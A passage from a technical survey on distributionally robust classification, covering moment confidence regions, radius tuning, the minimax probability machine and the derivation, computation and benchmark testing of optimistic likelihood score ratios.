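Both β and r shrink like 1/√n_c, so the class with fewer cases gets more regularisation. In their experiments this tended to produce better classifiers when data were limited. This can happen even when the bounds are very loose, because a classifier can benefit from a penalty that overstates the actual error.

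Delage and Ye's confidence region, which *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* (2022) reproduces, has the advantage of controlling each direction separately. The mean's squared Mahalanobis distance from μ̂ under Σ̂ must be at most γ₁. For every direction a, the mean squared deviation of aᵀx from aᵀμ̂ must be at most γ₂ aᵀΣ̂a. Delage and Ye assume that every member of the class is within Mahalanobis distance R of the mean, and give formulas for γ₁ and γ₂ that make the region contain the true moments with probability above 1−δ.

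These formulas require a lot of data. With two features, R = 4 and δ = 5%, γ₂ is finite only above about 3,100 cases. At 10,000 cases, γ₂ is 2.2 and the worst-case error at x₁ = 2 is 42%, compared with 21% for the chi-square radius with 95% coverage. For Gaussian data, *Globalized distributionally robust optimization based on samples* instead considers the exact distribution of the sample covariance matrix. A confidence region for the matrix's extreme eigenvalues is still hard to compute, so the Tracy-Widom distribution, which describes the largest eigenvalue in high dimension, serves as an approximation.

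Bounds that assume bounded data are more natural in control engineering, where disturbances are often bounded. *Data-driven distributionally robust MPC for constrained stochastic systems* (2021) derives an explicit radius for a set of second-moment matrices, and this radius depends only logarithmically on the number of features. But for two features within 4 units of the origin, 100 cases and δ = 5%, the radius is about 5, which is five times the variance of class 0.

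For sub-Gaussian data, *A Geometric Unification of Distributionally Robust Covariance Estimators* (2024) proves that a divergence ball around the sample covariance matrix is a valid confidence region at finite n if its radius is of order 1/√n. *SCOPE* (2025), which estimates a covariance matrix and its inverse together, repeats this result as a guideline for setting the radius. This radius is much larger than the 1/n of the limit theorem, probably because the proof covers many divergences at once and does not use the quadratic behaviour of D near zero. The loss in κ is proportional to √ρ, so quadrupling the sample halves the loss with a 1/n radius but reduces it by only 29% with a 1/√n radius.

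### A margin on the error instead of a set

Honorio and Jaakkola bound the effect of estimation on the worst-case error directly, without a moment uncertainty set. They start from the merged population used in their earlier bound, append a constant 1 to the features so that the cut-off becomes one of the weights, and multiply by the label to get a vector z. A linear rule with weights w is then wrong exactly when wᵀz ≤ 0. Its worst-case error is 1/(1+F), where F is the square of the mean of wᵀz divided by the variance of wᵀz. Pooling the classes uses all m training cases together, but it also assumes the class proportions of the training data.

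Their guarantees belong to the PAC-Bayes family, which concerns classifiers drawn at random. The learner fixes a distribution P over weight vectors in advance, sees the data, and then chooses a distribution Q from which to draw the classifier. The farther Q is from P, the larger the allowance for error. With probability at least 1−δ, the worst-case error computed from the sample moments differs from the one computed from the true moments, for every Q at once, by at most

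√( 18 max(1, K−1) (χ²(Q‖P)+1) / (mδ) )

plus a term of order 1/m. χ²(Q‖P) is the chi-square divergence of Q from P, and K is an upper bound on the mean of (zᵀM⁻¹z)², where M is the second-moment matrix of z. If z is sub-Gaussian and m is at least 16, the allowance is √((36/m)(KL(Q‖P) + 16 + ln(4/δ))) plus a term of order 1/m, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence in place of the chi-square one.

Honorio and Jaakkola call their bounds independent of dimension. This is doubtful for the general bound, because zᵀM⁻¹z always has mean d+1, so K is at least (d+1)². Even in the most favourable case, Q = P, where the learner has learned nothing from the data, reducing the allowance to 10 percentage points at δ = 5% takes at least 288,000 cases with two features and almost 16 million with twenty. The sub-Gaussian bound has no such factor and needs about 73,000 cases, but it can still grow with dimension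 when Q differs from P, because in many dimensions a Q concentrated near one direction is far from any evenly spread P.

The result also covers only the random classifier. The deterministic rule that uses the average weights can have up to twice the random classifier's error. Honorio and Jaakkola leave a guarantee for all weight vectors at once to future work. The rate in their bounds shows that the estimated worst-case error converges to the true one, but the bounds are of no use for setting an allowance in samples of ordinary size.

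### Cross-validation and other ways to tune the radius

*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) raises the same objection to concentration inequalities for Wasserstein balls and lists more adaptive choices, including the bootstrap and profile inference. For the divergence ball, the bootstrap draws new samples of size n with replacement from the n cases, computes D from each new sample's moments to the original ones, and uses a quantile of these values as the radius. This adapts to skewness and heavy tails without a formula for the limiting distribution. Profile inference requires only that the set be large enough to contain some distribution for which the truly optimal decision is optimal. The radius then depends on the decision's parameters, which directly addresses the problem that specifying a boundary takes far fewer numbers than specifying the whole covariance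 matrix.

The most common choice is cross-validation. Nguyen and colleagues use five-fold cross-validation as the alternative to their chi-square rule. They split the training data into five parts with the same class proportions, fit the classifier on four parts for each candidate radius, measure its accuracy on the fifth, and keep the radius with the best average accuracy. With ten candidates for each class, a full search over pairs takes 500 fits. The chi-square rule takes a single pass over the training data, and they report comparable accuracy in most cases.

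Cross-validation requires no tail assumption or limit theorem. It selects a radius for its average accuracy, so the selected radius may be zero, and it does not test whether the ball contains the true moments. For the MPM with the divergence ball, cross-validation cannot choose a radius when both classes have the same one, because every common radius gives the same boundary. It can compare pairs of unequal radii, but the guarantee for the selected pair has no known coverage.

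Cross-validation requires individual records, and a modeller who has them can bound the error of a finished rule much more tightly by testing it on held-out cases. If the rule makes 23 errors on 1,000 such cases, its error rate is at most a little over 3% with 95% confidence, provided that future cases come from the same population. The chi-square rule requires only d and n_c, so it also works for a modeller with only published means, covariances and case counts. It accounts only for sampling error. If the training cases are not independent, or the population may change before the rule is used, Nguyen and colleagues treat ρ as the modeller's judgement of how far the moments may have moved.

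## From worst-case to optimistic decision rules

The minimax probability machine (MPM) and its robust versions fix a boundary before any observation arrives, and they guarantee a limit on the share of each class that is misclassified. Someone classifying a single loan applicant may instead want to know how likely each label is to be wrong given that applicant's features x. Nguyen and colleagues start from that problem. Its exact solution uses both the highest and lowest likelihoods of x under the distributions considered for each class, while the optimistic score ratio uses only the highest.

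### Before and after seeing the point

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe the advance and pointwise problems as two games against a bookie who picks a distribution from the ambiguity set. In the advance problem, the bookie picks before x appears, and the best reply is the rule with the smallest worst-case error over the whole population. The MPM solves this problem for Chebyshev sets. In the pointwise problem, the bookie picks after seeing x, and the best reply is the label with the smallest worst-case probability of error at that x.

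When the set contains only one distribution, the Bayes rule solves both problems. With more than one, the solutions can conflict. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, two-thirds of all cases have label 1, and a feature with values 0 and 1 has an unknown relation to the label. A rule that ignores the feature and always predicts 1 has an error of 1/3 under every possible distribution. But once the feature is observed, the probability of label 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, because the feature might completely determine the label. The safest prediction is then a coin toss, with an error of 1/2. Statisticians call this widening of the possible probabilities dilation.

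Chebyshev sets dilate completely, meaning that either label could be certainly wrong at any point. In the running example, (0, 0) is the mean of class 0, but class 0 may put no probability there while class 1 puts 10% there, which would make label 0 certainly wrong. Other distributions in the sets would make label 1 certainly wrong there. The pointwise problem therefore gives no reason to prefer either label anywhere, even though splitting the classes at the line x₁ = 2 guarantees an error of at most 20% in each class.

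Grünwald and Halpern prove, for finitely many outcomes, that solving the problem point by point also solves the advance problem if the set is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of a possible distribution of x with possible label probabilities at each x. Class-conditional ambiguity sets with known class proportions are not rectangular. The bookie can claim that class 0 is certain at any one point, but not at every point if half the population belongs to class 1.

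Huber's robust tests and the moment-constrained tests of Magesh and colleagues address the advance problem. *Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül and Zoubir, 2015) also addresses it, allowing for modelling errors within a relative-entropy distance of known distributions. Gül and Zoubir combine their test with Huber's to cover outliers as well.

### The exact rule at one point

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the class proportions are known and that every distribution in a class's ambiguity set has a positive density at x. Let f_c max and f_c min be the highest and lowest densities that class c's set allows at x.

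If the label is 1, the probability of error is

π₀f₀ / (π₀f₀ + π₁f₁)

This rises with f₀ and falls with f₁. The two sets are separate, so the adversary can choose f₀ max and f₁ min together. If the label is 0, the worst case is the reverse, f₁ max with f₀ min. Label 1 is therefore at least as good when

π₀f₀max / (π₀f₀max + π₁f₁min) ≤ π₁f₁max / (π₀f₀min + π₁f₁max)

Cross-multiplying produces the term π₀π₁·f₀max·f₁max on both sides. After cancelling it, the condition is

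f₁max·f₁min·π₁² ≥ f₀max·f₀min·π₀²

Dividing by f₀max·f₁min·π₁² gives the form in which Nguyen and colleagues state the result, as their Proposition 1.1. The best label is 1 exactly when

f₁max / f₀max ≥ τ(x), where τ(x) = π₀²·f₀min / (π₁²·f₁min)

The product form is easier to interpret because, in logarithms, it compares the midpoints of the two classes' log-likelihood ranges, after adding ln π_c to each. Raising a class's lowest log-likelihood therefore helps it as much as raising its highest by the same amount. At radius zero, the highest and lowest densities are equal, and the comparison reduces to the Bayes rule.

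The optimistic score ratio comes from how the inequality is arranged, not from the problem itself. Dividing the inequality differently puts f₁min/f₀min on the left and the maximal densities in the threshold, so the rule could equally be called a pessimistic score ratio. Any classifier can be written as "ratio at least τ(x)" if the threshold may depend freely on x, so the content of the proposition is in the formula for τ(x).

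The rule also does not depend on how optimistic the decision-maker is. Suppose the ambiguity sets allow the probability of class 1 at x to range from l to u. The error of label 1 then ranges from 1−u to 1−l, and the error of label 0 from l to u. Both ranges have the same width, so comparing their worst ends, their best ends or any fixed mixture of the two gives label 1 when l + u ≥ 1. *Stochastic Optimization Models for Location and Inventory Prepositioning of Disaster Relief Supplies* (2020) says that Hurwicz was arguably the first to propose such mixtures, in 1951. With two labels and equally weighted errors, Hurwicz's criterion gives the product rule at every degree of optimism, and the optimistic score ratio is a different rule.

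Nguyen and colleagues consider only fixed labels, but randomising would change the answer. If the range from l to u includes 1/2, a coin toss has an error of exactly 1/2 whatever the bookie does. A fixed label can guarantee an error that low only if the range starts or ends at 1/2.

### Dropping the worst explanation

The exact rule requires the minimal densities. When the ambiguity set contains distributions of every shape, the natural score is the probability of the point x itself. Its minimum is zero for both classes, so the product rule compares zero with zero.

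For Gaussian classes the minimum is positive, but finding it means minimising a non-convex function over a non-convex set. This problem can be reduced to a search over two numbers, however many features there are, although Nguyen and colleagues write that they are "not aware of any tractable approach". After the features are rescaled so that the estimated covariance matrix is the identity, the worst mean for any given covariance matrix in the set lies directly away from x. For any given set of variances along the principal axes, the worst orientation points the narrowest axis at x. Setting the derivatives to zero then shows that the other d−1 axes must all have the same variance.

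Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian Recourse*, found a reduction of this kind for a different ambiguity set, made of Gaussian mixtures within a Wasserstein distance of the training data. Finding either the highest or the lowest likelihood splits into a separate two-variable problem for each training case. They needed both likelihoods because they advised rejected applicants on how to change a decision by minimising the worst-case odds of another rejection, which are proportional to f₀max/f₁min.

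The 2020 classifier avoids the minimum by replacing τ(x) with a constant, chosen to label as many training cases correctly as possible. It loses the worst-case guarantee, because Proposition 1.1 covers only the threshold τ(x). With a constant threshold, the rule may choose the label with the larger worst-case error at x, and the derivation does not bound its error over the population. Tuning the constant also requires individual records, so a modeller with only summary statistics has to set it by judgement.

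With exact moments, scores based on point probabilities and a threshold of 1, the optimistic rule picks the class with the smaller Mahalanobis distance. In the running example, it shares the MPM's 20% guarantee, but this does not hold in general. If a single feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in class 0, and mean 4 and standard deviation 3 in class 1, the MPM boundary is at 1 and guarantees an error of at most 50% in each class. The optimistic rule also assigns everything below −2 to class 1, which raises its worst-case error in class 0 to 55.6%. With one feature and standard deviations 1 and s > 1, the optimistic rule keeps the MPM's guarantee only if κ*² is at least s − 1.

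### A likelihood ratio test without a charge

The optimistic score ratio is a generalised likelihood ratio test. Statisticians have long used such tests to compare composite hypotheses, which allow many distributions. The test represents each hypothesis by the distribution that fits the data best and takes the ratio of the two likelihoods. Here, one hypothesis is that x came from some distribution in class 1's ambiguity set, and the other is that it came from some distribution in class 0's. Nguyen and colleagues mention the connection and leave it for later work.

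Unlike the textbook test, though, the optimistic score has no penalty for moving a class's moments within the allowed radius. If the classes are Gaussian, moving the moments a divergence D from their estimates lowers the log-likelihood of the class's n training cases by nD/2. A test that used all the data would therefore maximise the log-likelihood of x minus nD/2, and the solution is the mean and covariance of the class with x added as one more case. With 20 cases, two features and a point two standard deviations from the mean, this test moves the moments by D = 0.017. The optimistic score may move them by up to 0.218, the median chi-square radius for the same class.

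The best evidence for this kind of test comes from a related problem, in which an adversary can shift each feature by up to ε. *Generalized Likelihood Ratio Test for Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani, 2021) studies this problem for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. Its test estimates the shift that best explains x under each class, removes it, and picks the class whose mean is then closer. The paper compares this test with the known minimax rule, which is linear, ignores every feature whose mean is smaller than ε, and shrinks the others.

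The test adapts to the actual attack. One of the paper's examples has 20 features, noise of standard deviation 1 and ε = 1. Two features have mean 1.1 and eighteen have mean 0.9, so the minimax rule uses only the first two. Without an attack, the minimax rule's error is 6% by the paper's formulas, while the test's error is well under 1%.

Under the full attack, the minimax rule errs 44% of the time and the test about 60%, which is worse than chance. The attack moves a mean of 0.9 to −0.1, which is closer to the wrong class's mean than to the right one, and the test includes eighteen such features. Puranik and colleagues show that the test's performance under the worst attack approaches the minimax rule's when the signal is strong relative to the noise, and they describe the test as competitive in simulations. When the signal is weak, as in this example, the test can do worse than the minimax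 rule.

They also argue, on practical grounds, that minimax rules are hard to derive beyond a few simple cases, whereas the test applies directly to any number of classes. Optimistic scores do too, since one can compute them for each class separately.

### The advantage of a larger set

The most serious objection to optimistic rules is that they favour the class about which the modeller knows less, usually the one with fewer cases. This happens because enlarging a class's ambiguity set can raise the highest likelihood of a point but never lower it.

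For a Gaussian class with two features, the chi-square rule gives a radius of about 0.5 for 22 cases at 95% coverage. At a radius of 0.5, the highest likelihood is 1.9 times its value at radius zero at the class mean, 4.2 times at two standard deviations and about 225 times at four. A tuned constant threshold can cancel an advantage that is the same everywhere, but not one that grows with distance from the mean.

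The next table shows the results at (2, 0) in the running example when class 0 has radius 0 and class 1 has radius 0.5. The class proportions are equal and the optimistic thresholds are 1. The likelihoods are relative to class 0's.

| Rule | Class 0 | Class 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, estimated moments | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact pointwise rule, Gaussian (highest × lowest likelihood) | 1 | 2.12 × 0.024 = 0.05 | 0 |
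| Optimistic Gaussian score | 1 | 2.12 | 1 |
| Optimistic point probability, any shape | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1 |
| MPM with the same radii | | boundary at x₁ = 1.12 | 1 |

The exact pointwise rule counts uncertainty about class 1 against that class. At two standard deviations, a radius of 0.5 raises the highest log-likelihood by 1.4 and lowers the lowest by 3.0, so the midpoint falls. The probability of class 1 at this point can range from 2% to 68%, so label 1 could have up to a 98% chance of being wrong, and label 0 up to 68%.

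The objection is not decisive, because the pointwise problem is not the only one worth solving. The robust MPM, which solves the advance problem for linear rules, also assigns (2, 0) to class 1. The less familiar class is harder to protect from misclassification, so protecting both classes equally requires moving the boundary away from it.

The agreement with the optimistic rule arises because the optimistic point probability of x equals the largest probability that any distribution in the ambiguity set can assign to the half-space whose boundary touches the class's ellipsoid at x. The point probability cannot be larger, since x lies in the half-space, and it is not smaller, because changing the moments in other directions does not increase the half-space's largest probability, and under the worst-case moments x is still the half-space's nearest point to the mean. At the point where the robust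 MPM boundary touches both ellipsoids, the two worst-case errors are equal, so the two optimistic scores are equal too. The boundary of the optimistic rule with threshold 1 therefore passes through the same point, here (1.12, 0).

This is a better defence of optimistic scores than Proposition 1.1. It covers scores based on point probabilities with a threshold of 1, but not a threshold tuned for training accuracy. It also doesn't help a user who thinks errors in the well-documented class are worse. That user should raise the threshold or give the classes different weights.

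### When optimism is reasonable

Authors use the word "optimistic" in two senses. In *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (Tsang and Shehadeh, 2024), an optimistic decision-maker trusts a single distribution, and the proposed method produces a range of decisions between the optimistic one and the worst-case one. Quadratic discriminant analysis with estimated moments would be optimistic in this sense. The optimistic score instead uses the most favourable distribution in a set of distributions.

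Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, relate the choice between worst-case and optimistic rules to timing. If the population may shift after the decision, the decision-maker should minimise the worst-case loss. If the data were contaminated before the decision, the statistician can try to correct for it by minimising the loss over both the decision and a set of plausible clean distributions. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (2024) draws the same distinction.

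A classifier that has already seen x is in a position somewhat like the statistician's, because any distortion of the training moments has already happened and x is new evidence about the true ones. But a statistician correcting outliers has a whole sample and knows which population it describes, while the classifier has one point from an unknown class. The optimistic score adjusts the moments of both classes to fit x, which is a correction for the class that produced x but has no basis for the other.

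Economists sometimes treat best-case beliefs as a bias. *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking* (2024) models people who choose an action and also choose, from a set of beliefs, the one that makes their prospects look best. This criticism doesn't apply well to optimistic scores. They favour distributions that fit the observation, which doesn't benefit the person classifying, and both classes are treated the same except for the size of their sets.

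Exploration is another reason to use an optimistic rule. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) considers Markov decision processes, models of repeated choice under uncertainty, and proposes using the best case when the decision-maker wants to learn more about the environment. The optimistic problem there is non-convex in general and harder than the pessimistic one, whereas in classification the optimistic score is easier to compute.

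There is usually no such motive in classification, because the classifier's choice doesn't affect whether the true label emerges later. Lending is an exception, because a lender finds out whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan. If there is little data on repayers, optimistically labelling doubtful applicants as repayers produces cases that would shrink that class's ambiguity set. If there is little data on defaulters instead, the same optimism leads to more refusals, from which the lender learns nothing.

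## Computing optimistic scores and testing them

An optimistic score is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, and it must be computed for every new case. For the divergence ball, Nguyen and colleagues reduce this to a search over one number, regardless of the number of features. They do this for two scores: the highest probability that any distribution in the set gives to the point x, and the highest density that any Gaussian in the set gives to it.

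### Distributions of any shape

If a class has a known mean and covariance matrix, the single-point bound gives the highest probability that x can have, 1/(1+(x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ)). If the pair may move within the ball D ≤ ρ, the best explanation of x is the pair that brings x closest to the class mean, measured in that pair's own standard deviations. The score is therefore 1/(1+s), where s is the solution of

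minimise (x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ) subject to D ≤ ρ

Let v = x−μ̂, and let δ² = vᵀΣ̂⁻¹v be the squared Mahalanobis distance under the estimates. The derivation attaches a multiplier γ ≥ 0 to the constraint and minimises

(x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ) + γ(D−ρ)

without any constraint. Inside the ball, D−ρ is never positive, so this minimum is at most s for every γ.

Only two terms contain the mean, (x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ) and γ(μ−μ̂)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ−μ̂). Whatever Σ is, their sum is smallest at

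μ = (x + γμ̂)/(1+γ)

which lies on the line from μ̂ to x, a fraction 1/(1+γ) of the way along. The two terms then add up to γ/(1+γ) times vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

The terms that contain Σ are now

γ [ Tr(AΣ⁻¹) + log det Σ ], where A = Σ̂ + vvᵀ/(1+γ)

and an expression of this form is smallest at Σ = A. The best covariance matrix is thus the estimate, stretched in the direction of x and unchanged otherwise. Its determinant is det Σ̂ times 1 + δ²/(1+γ). After substitution the trace cancels the d in the formula for D, and what remains is a function of γ alone:

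g(γ) = γ [ log(1 + δ²/(1+γ)) − ρ ]

Each γ gives a lower bound on s, and the largest of these bounds is s itself. This last step needs convexity, which the ball does not always have in the mean and covariance. It does have it in the variables Σ⁻¹ and Σ⁻¹μ. The squared distance from x is convex in them too, so the theory of convex duality applies and leaves no gap. Hence

score of x = 1 / (1 + max over γ ≥ 0 of g(γ))

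The function g is concave, so maximising it is a convex problem in one variable. At a positive maximum its slope is zero:

log(1 + δ²/(1+γ)) − γδ²/((1+γ)(1+γ+δ²)) = ρ

The left-hand side falls steadily as γ grows, so bisection finds the solution. The number of features appears nowhere except through δ².

At the point (2, 0) of the running example, δ² is 4 for both classes. With ρ = 0.1, the solution is γ ≈ 7.67 and the score rises from 0.200 to 0.318. With ρ = 0.5, the solution is γ ≈ 1.84 and the score is 0.589. For class 0, the distribution that gives the score of 0.589 has mean (0.70, 0) and a standard deviation of 1.55 in the first feature, and it puts 58.9% of the class exactly at (2, 0).

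The score depends only on δ² and ρ, so equal radii give equal scores here and the tie at radius zero remains. At any point, if both classes have the same radius and the threshold is 1, the rule picks the class with the smaller estimated Mahalanobis distance, however large the radius, unless both scores have reached 1. Unequal radii can change the label. With ρ = 0.1 for class 0 and 0.5 for class 1, the ratio at (2, 0) is 0.589/0.318 = 1.85 in favour of class 1.

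However, a larger radius can raise a point's score only by a limited factor. At ρ = 0.5, the ball allows no variance above 3.31 times its estimate, and the score cannot rise by more than that factor. At four standard deviations, the score rises from 0.059 to 0.193, a factor of 3.3. The Gaussian score grew about 225-fold at the same distance and radius, so a wrong radius for one class does far more damage with the Gaussian score.

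### Where every point scores 1

If the ball lets the class mean move all the way to x, a distribution with mean x can put nearly all of its mass at x or, in the limit, all of it. The cheapest way to move the mean there is to set Σ = Σ̂ + vvᵀ, which costs a divergence of log(1+δ²). So the score is 1 whenever

δ² ≤ e^ρ − 1

In terms of g, this is the case where the slope at γ = 0 is not positive.

For ρ = 0.5, each region extends 0.81 standard deviations from its estimated mean, and in the running example the two regions are far apart. They first touch when ρ = log 5 ≈ 1.61, at the point (2, 0). For larger ρ, both scores equal 1 throughout the overlap, so every point there goes to class 1 if the threshold τ is at most 1, and to class 0 otherwise.

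Such ties are a serious problem when the radius comes from the chi-square rule and there are many features. A typical member of a class with d features has a squared distance of about d from its own mean, so it scores 1 in its own class once ρ exceeds log(1+d). With the median radius, this happens with fewer than about 75 cases for 20 features and fewer than about 460 for 60. On the sonar data, where the median radius was 21, every point within about 36,000 standard deviations of both means scores 1 for both classes, so the score contains no information.

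### The Gaussian score

If the classes are Gaussian, the score is the highest density at x, and it is convenient to work with

L = −log det Σ − (x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ)

which is twice the log-density without its constant. The maximisation over the ball goes through the same steps. The best mean is again (x+γμ̂)/(1+γ). The objective now contains a log-determinant of its own, which rewards a concentrated distribution, and the best covariance matrix becomes

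Σ = γ/(1+γ) × [ Σ̂ + vvᵀ/(1+γ) ]

The ball therefore shrinks the class in every direction that is irrelevant to x and stretches it towards x only as far as is worthwhile. The highest value of L is

−log det Σ̂ − d − max over γ > 0 of { (1+γ)[ d log(γ/(1+γ)) + log(1 + δ²/(1+γ)) ] − γρ }

This is again a concave maximisation in one variable, and Nguyen and colleagues give its first and second derivatives for use in a Newton method. Here d does appear, because all d variances can shrink.

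Adding x as one more case to a class of γ cases with the estimated moments gives the same μ and Σ as these two formulas. The likelihood ratio test that uses all the data adds x to the n cases the class really has, while the optimistic score adds it to a much smaller imaginary sample of γ cases. For a class of 20 cases with two features, the median chi-square radius is 0.218, and γ is about 3.7 when x is two standard deviations from the mean.

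The table gives both scores at (2, 0), with the same radius for each class.

| ρ | Any shape, both classes | γ | Gaussian L, class 0 | Gaussian L, class 1 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | – | −4.00 | −5.39 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.318 | 7.67 | −2.41 | −3.80 | 6.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.589 | 1.84 | −1.11 | −2.50 | 1.88 |

At ρ = 0.5, the best Gaussian for class 0 has mean (0.69, 0) and variances 1.56 and 0.65. Class 0 has the higher score at every common radius, by log 4 ≈ 1.39, because the classes have the same δ² and differ only in det Σ̂. With unequal radii, the result depends on their values. Radii of 0 for class 0 and 0.1 for class 1 give scores of −4.00 and −3.80, so class 1 has the higher score. Radii of 0.1 and 0.5 give −2.41 and −2.50, so class 0 has the higher score by 0.09.

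Elsewhere, equal radii do move the Gaussian boundary. As ρ grows, each extra unit of δ² adds less to a class's penalty. Raising ρ to 0.5 lowers the penalty at (2, 0) from 1 to 0.42, while the advantage of the narrower class stays at 1.39. Along the first feature, the boundary between the means moves from 2.22 to about 2.54. If the classes are Gaussian with the estimated moments, this shift raises the average error slightly, from 2.1% to 2.4%.

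### Radius zero

With no allowance for error, the two scores give the Mahalanobis rule and quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA). QDA accounts for the class proportions through a threshold of π₀/π₁. If the classes also share one covariance matrix, QDA becomes linear discriminant analysis, and the Mahalanobis rule is equivalent to it when the classes are equally common.

Moving the threshold away from 1 affects the two scores very differently. Take one feature with variance 1 in both classes, mean 0 in class 0 and mean 4 in class 1, and a threshold of 2. The Gaussian rule shifts its cut-off from 2 to 2.17. The other rule labels x as class 1 only between 2.43 and 13.57. It assigns a point at 20 to class 0, even though the point is closer to the class 1 mean, because far from both means both probabilities are tiny and their ratio approaches 1, which is below the threshold. Tuning the threshold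 on training cases near the two means could easily produce this behaviour without anyone noticing.

### Scores and worst-case errors are the same numbers

The score of 0.589 at (2, 0) equals the worst-case error of the boundary x₁ = 2 at the same radius, which is why the optimistic rule agrees with the robust minimax probability machine at the point where the ellipsoids touch. More generally, the worst-case error of any half-space H is the largest optimistic score of any point in H. For a single pair of mean and covariance, this follows from the bound for convex sets. When the pair ranges over the ball, the worst-case error is the maximum over pairs of the maximum over points. The largest score in H takes the same two maxima in the other order, so the two are equal.

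The argument for the divergence ball also holds for every other moment uncertainty set, including the box and the Gelbrich set, and for any convex region in place of the half-space. For a nonconvex region, the largest score is only a lower bound on the worst-case error.

In the divergence ball, the score falls as δ grows, so the point in H with the highest score is the one nearest to μ̂, measured in estimated standard deviations. For x₁ ≥ 2 and class 0, that point is (2, 0). The earlier hyperplane calculation searched over the worst mean and variance of a weighted sum, and the calculation with γ is the dual of the same problem, so a modeller can use one routine for both.

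By the identity, a class's score at x is also the smallest worst-case error for that class among linear boundaries that assign x to the other class. A low score for class 0 therefore means that a linear boundary can assign x, and everything beyond it, to class 1 with little risk to class 0. Comparing the two scores is sensible for a cautious classifier, even if the distributions behind them are unrealistic.

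### The algorithm and its cost

Nguyen and colleagues assemble the classifier as follows.

1. Estimate the mean and covariance matrix of each class.
2. Choose the radii, either by dividing a chi-square quantile by n_c or by cross-validation.
3. Compute both scores for every training case and take the ratio.
4. Choose the threshold τ that labels the most training cases correctly.
5. For a new x, compute the two scores and assign class 1 if the ratio is at least τ.

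With n training cases and d features, computing the moments takes about nd² operations and inverting the two matrices takes about d³. Each score then needs one quadratic form, which takes d² operations, and a one-dimensional search whose running time does not depend on d. For 1,000 cases with 20 features, scoring the whole training set under both classes takes about 800,000 multiplications plus the searches. Sorting the ratios then leaves at most 1,001 thresholds to compare. Labelling a new case takes about 800 multiplications and two searches, which is little more computation than ordinary QDA needs. The minimax probability machine (MPM) needs only one weighted sum of 20 features per new case, but training it requires solving a cone program.

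Step 4 has a weakness when a class is small, because the training cases helped to determine μ̂ and Σ̂ and so lie closer to their own class than new cases will. If Σ̂ is computed with divisor n, the size of the class, the average squared distance of the training cases from their own mean is exactly d. For a new member of a Gaussian class, it is d(n+1)/(n−d−2) on average. With 20 features and 1,000 cases in the class, these averages are 20 and 20.5. With 18 features and 35 cases, they are 18 and 43, and a threshold that suits the training cases may be badly wrong for new ones. Scoring each training case with a mean and covariance estimated without it would remove the bias.

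### The experiments of 2020

Nguyen and colleagues tested the classifier on 11 public benchmark data sets from the UCI repository. They compared seven methods, including the optimistic ratio with cross-validated radii and with chi-square radii. In each of ten trials, they trained on a random 75% of the cases and tested on the rest. They reported average accuracy.

The methods differed little on most of the data sets. Ten trials are too few to rank methods that are a point apart, and more trials on the same data would not help much, because with 300 cases an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 points from the number of cases alone. All the methods see the same cases, so the differences between their accuracies are somewhat more reliable than the accuracies themselves. Still, the optimistic ratio seems to have matched its competitors without clearly beating them.

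The important exception is the climate data, where accuracy was 89.3% with chi-square radii and 94.8% with cross-validated ones, a difference of about seven cases in a test set of 135. The data cover 540 runs of a climate model with 18 input parameters, and 46 of the runs crashed. Always predicting success would therefore be right 91.5% of the time, which is better than the classifier with chi-square radii.

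The likely cause is the size of the radii. A training set with about 35 crashes and 370 successes has median radii of about 5.5 for crashes and 0.5 for successes. When the score allows distributions of any shape, a radius of 5.5 gives a score of 1 to every point within 15 standard deviations of the average crash. A typical run is only four or five standard deviations away, so the score hardly distinguishes crashes from other runs. The Gaussian score has no such plateau, but it also flattens. The chi-square rule is meant to give a ball that contains the true moments, but with 35 cases in 18 dimensions, such a ball is too large to classify with. Cross-validation can choose a smaller ball that probably misses the true moments but works better.

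The method is intended for limited data, but its formula for the radius did worst when a class had too few cases to spare any for validation, which is when the formula is most convenient.

### The Gaussian predecessor

Two 2019 papers introduced optimistic likelihoods. In *Calculating Optimistic Likelihoods Using (Geodesically) Convex Optimization*, Nguyen, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2019) consider Gaussian classes whose covariance matrix may vary while the mean stays fixed at its estimate. Their Kullback-Leibler version has the same structure as the Gaussian score above, with x as a batch of one or more observations, and it also reduces to a convex problem in a single variable γ. Each evaluation involves a determinant, which takes d³ operations for a large batch but becomes an ordinary logarithm for a single observation. The paper limits the divergence, which is half of D, so a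 radius of 0.25 there corresponds to 0.5 here.

They justify the fixed mean with a simulation. For samples of 20 to 100 Gaussian cases, the divergence caused by error in the covariance matrix was about ten times that caused by error in the mean. This ratio depends heavily on the number of features, d, because in large samples the two parts average d(d+1)/2 and d, so a ratio of ten corresponds to about 19 features. With two features the ratio is only 1.5, and fixing the mean limits the rise in L considerably. At (2, 0), class 0's L rises from −4 to only −1.96 at D ≤ 0.5, compared with −1.11 when the mean can also move.

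Their other version measures the change in covariance by the Fisher-Rao distance. The likelihood is not convex in the covariance matrix, and the ball is not convex in the inverse matrix, but both become convex when shortest paths under the Fisher-Rao distance replace straight lines between matrices. Each iteration of the algorithm steps along such a path in the direction that raises the likelihood fastest and, if the result is outside the ball, moves it to the nearest matrix inside. The algorithm also averages the iterates along shortest paths. Each of these calculations has a closed form but takes about d³ operations. In tests with 10 to 100 features, the number of iterations grew in proportion to d, so one score takes roughly d⁴ operations, against d² for the divergence. The method also cannot let the mean and covariance move together, because no closed form is known for the distance between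 Gaussians that differ in both.

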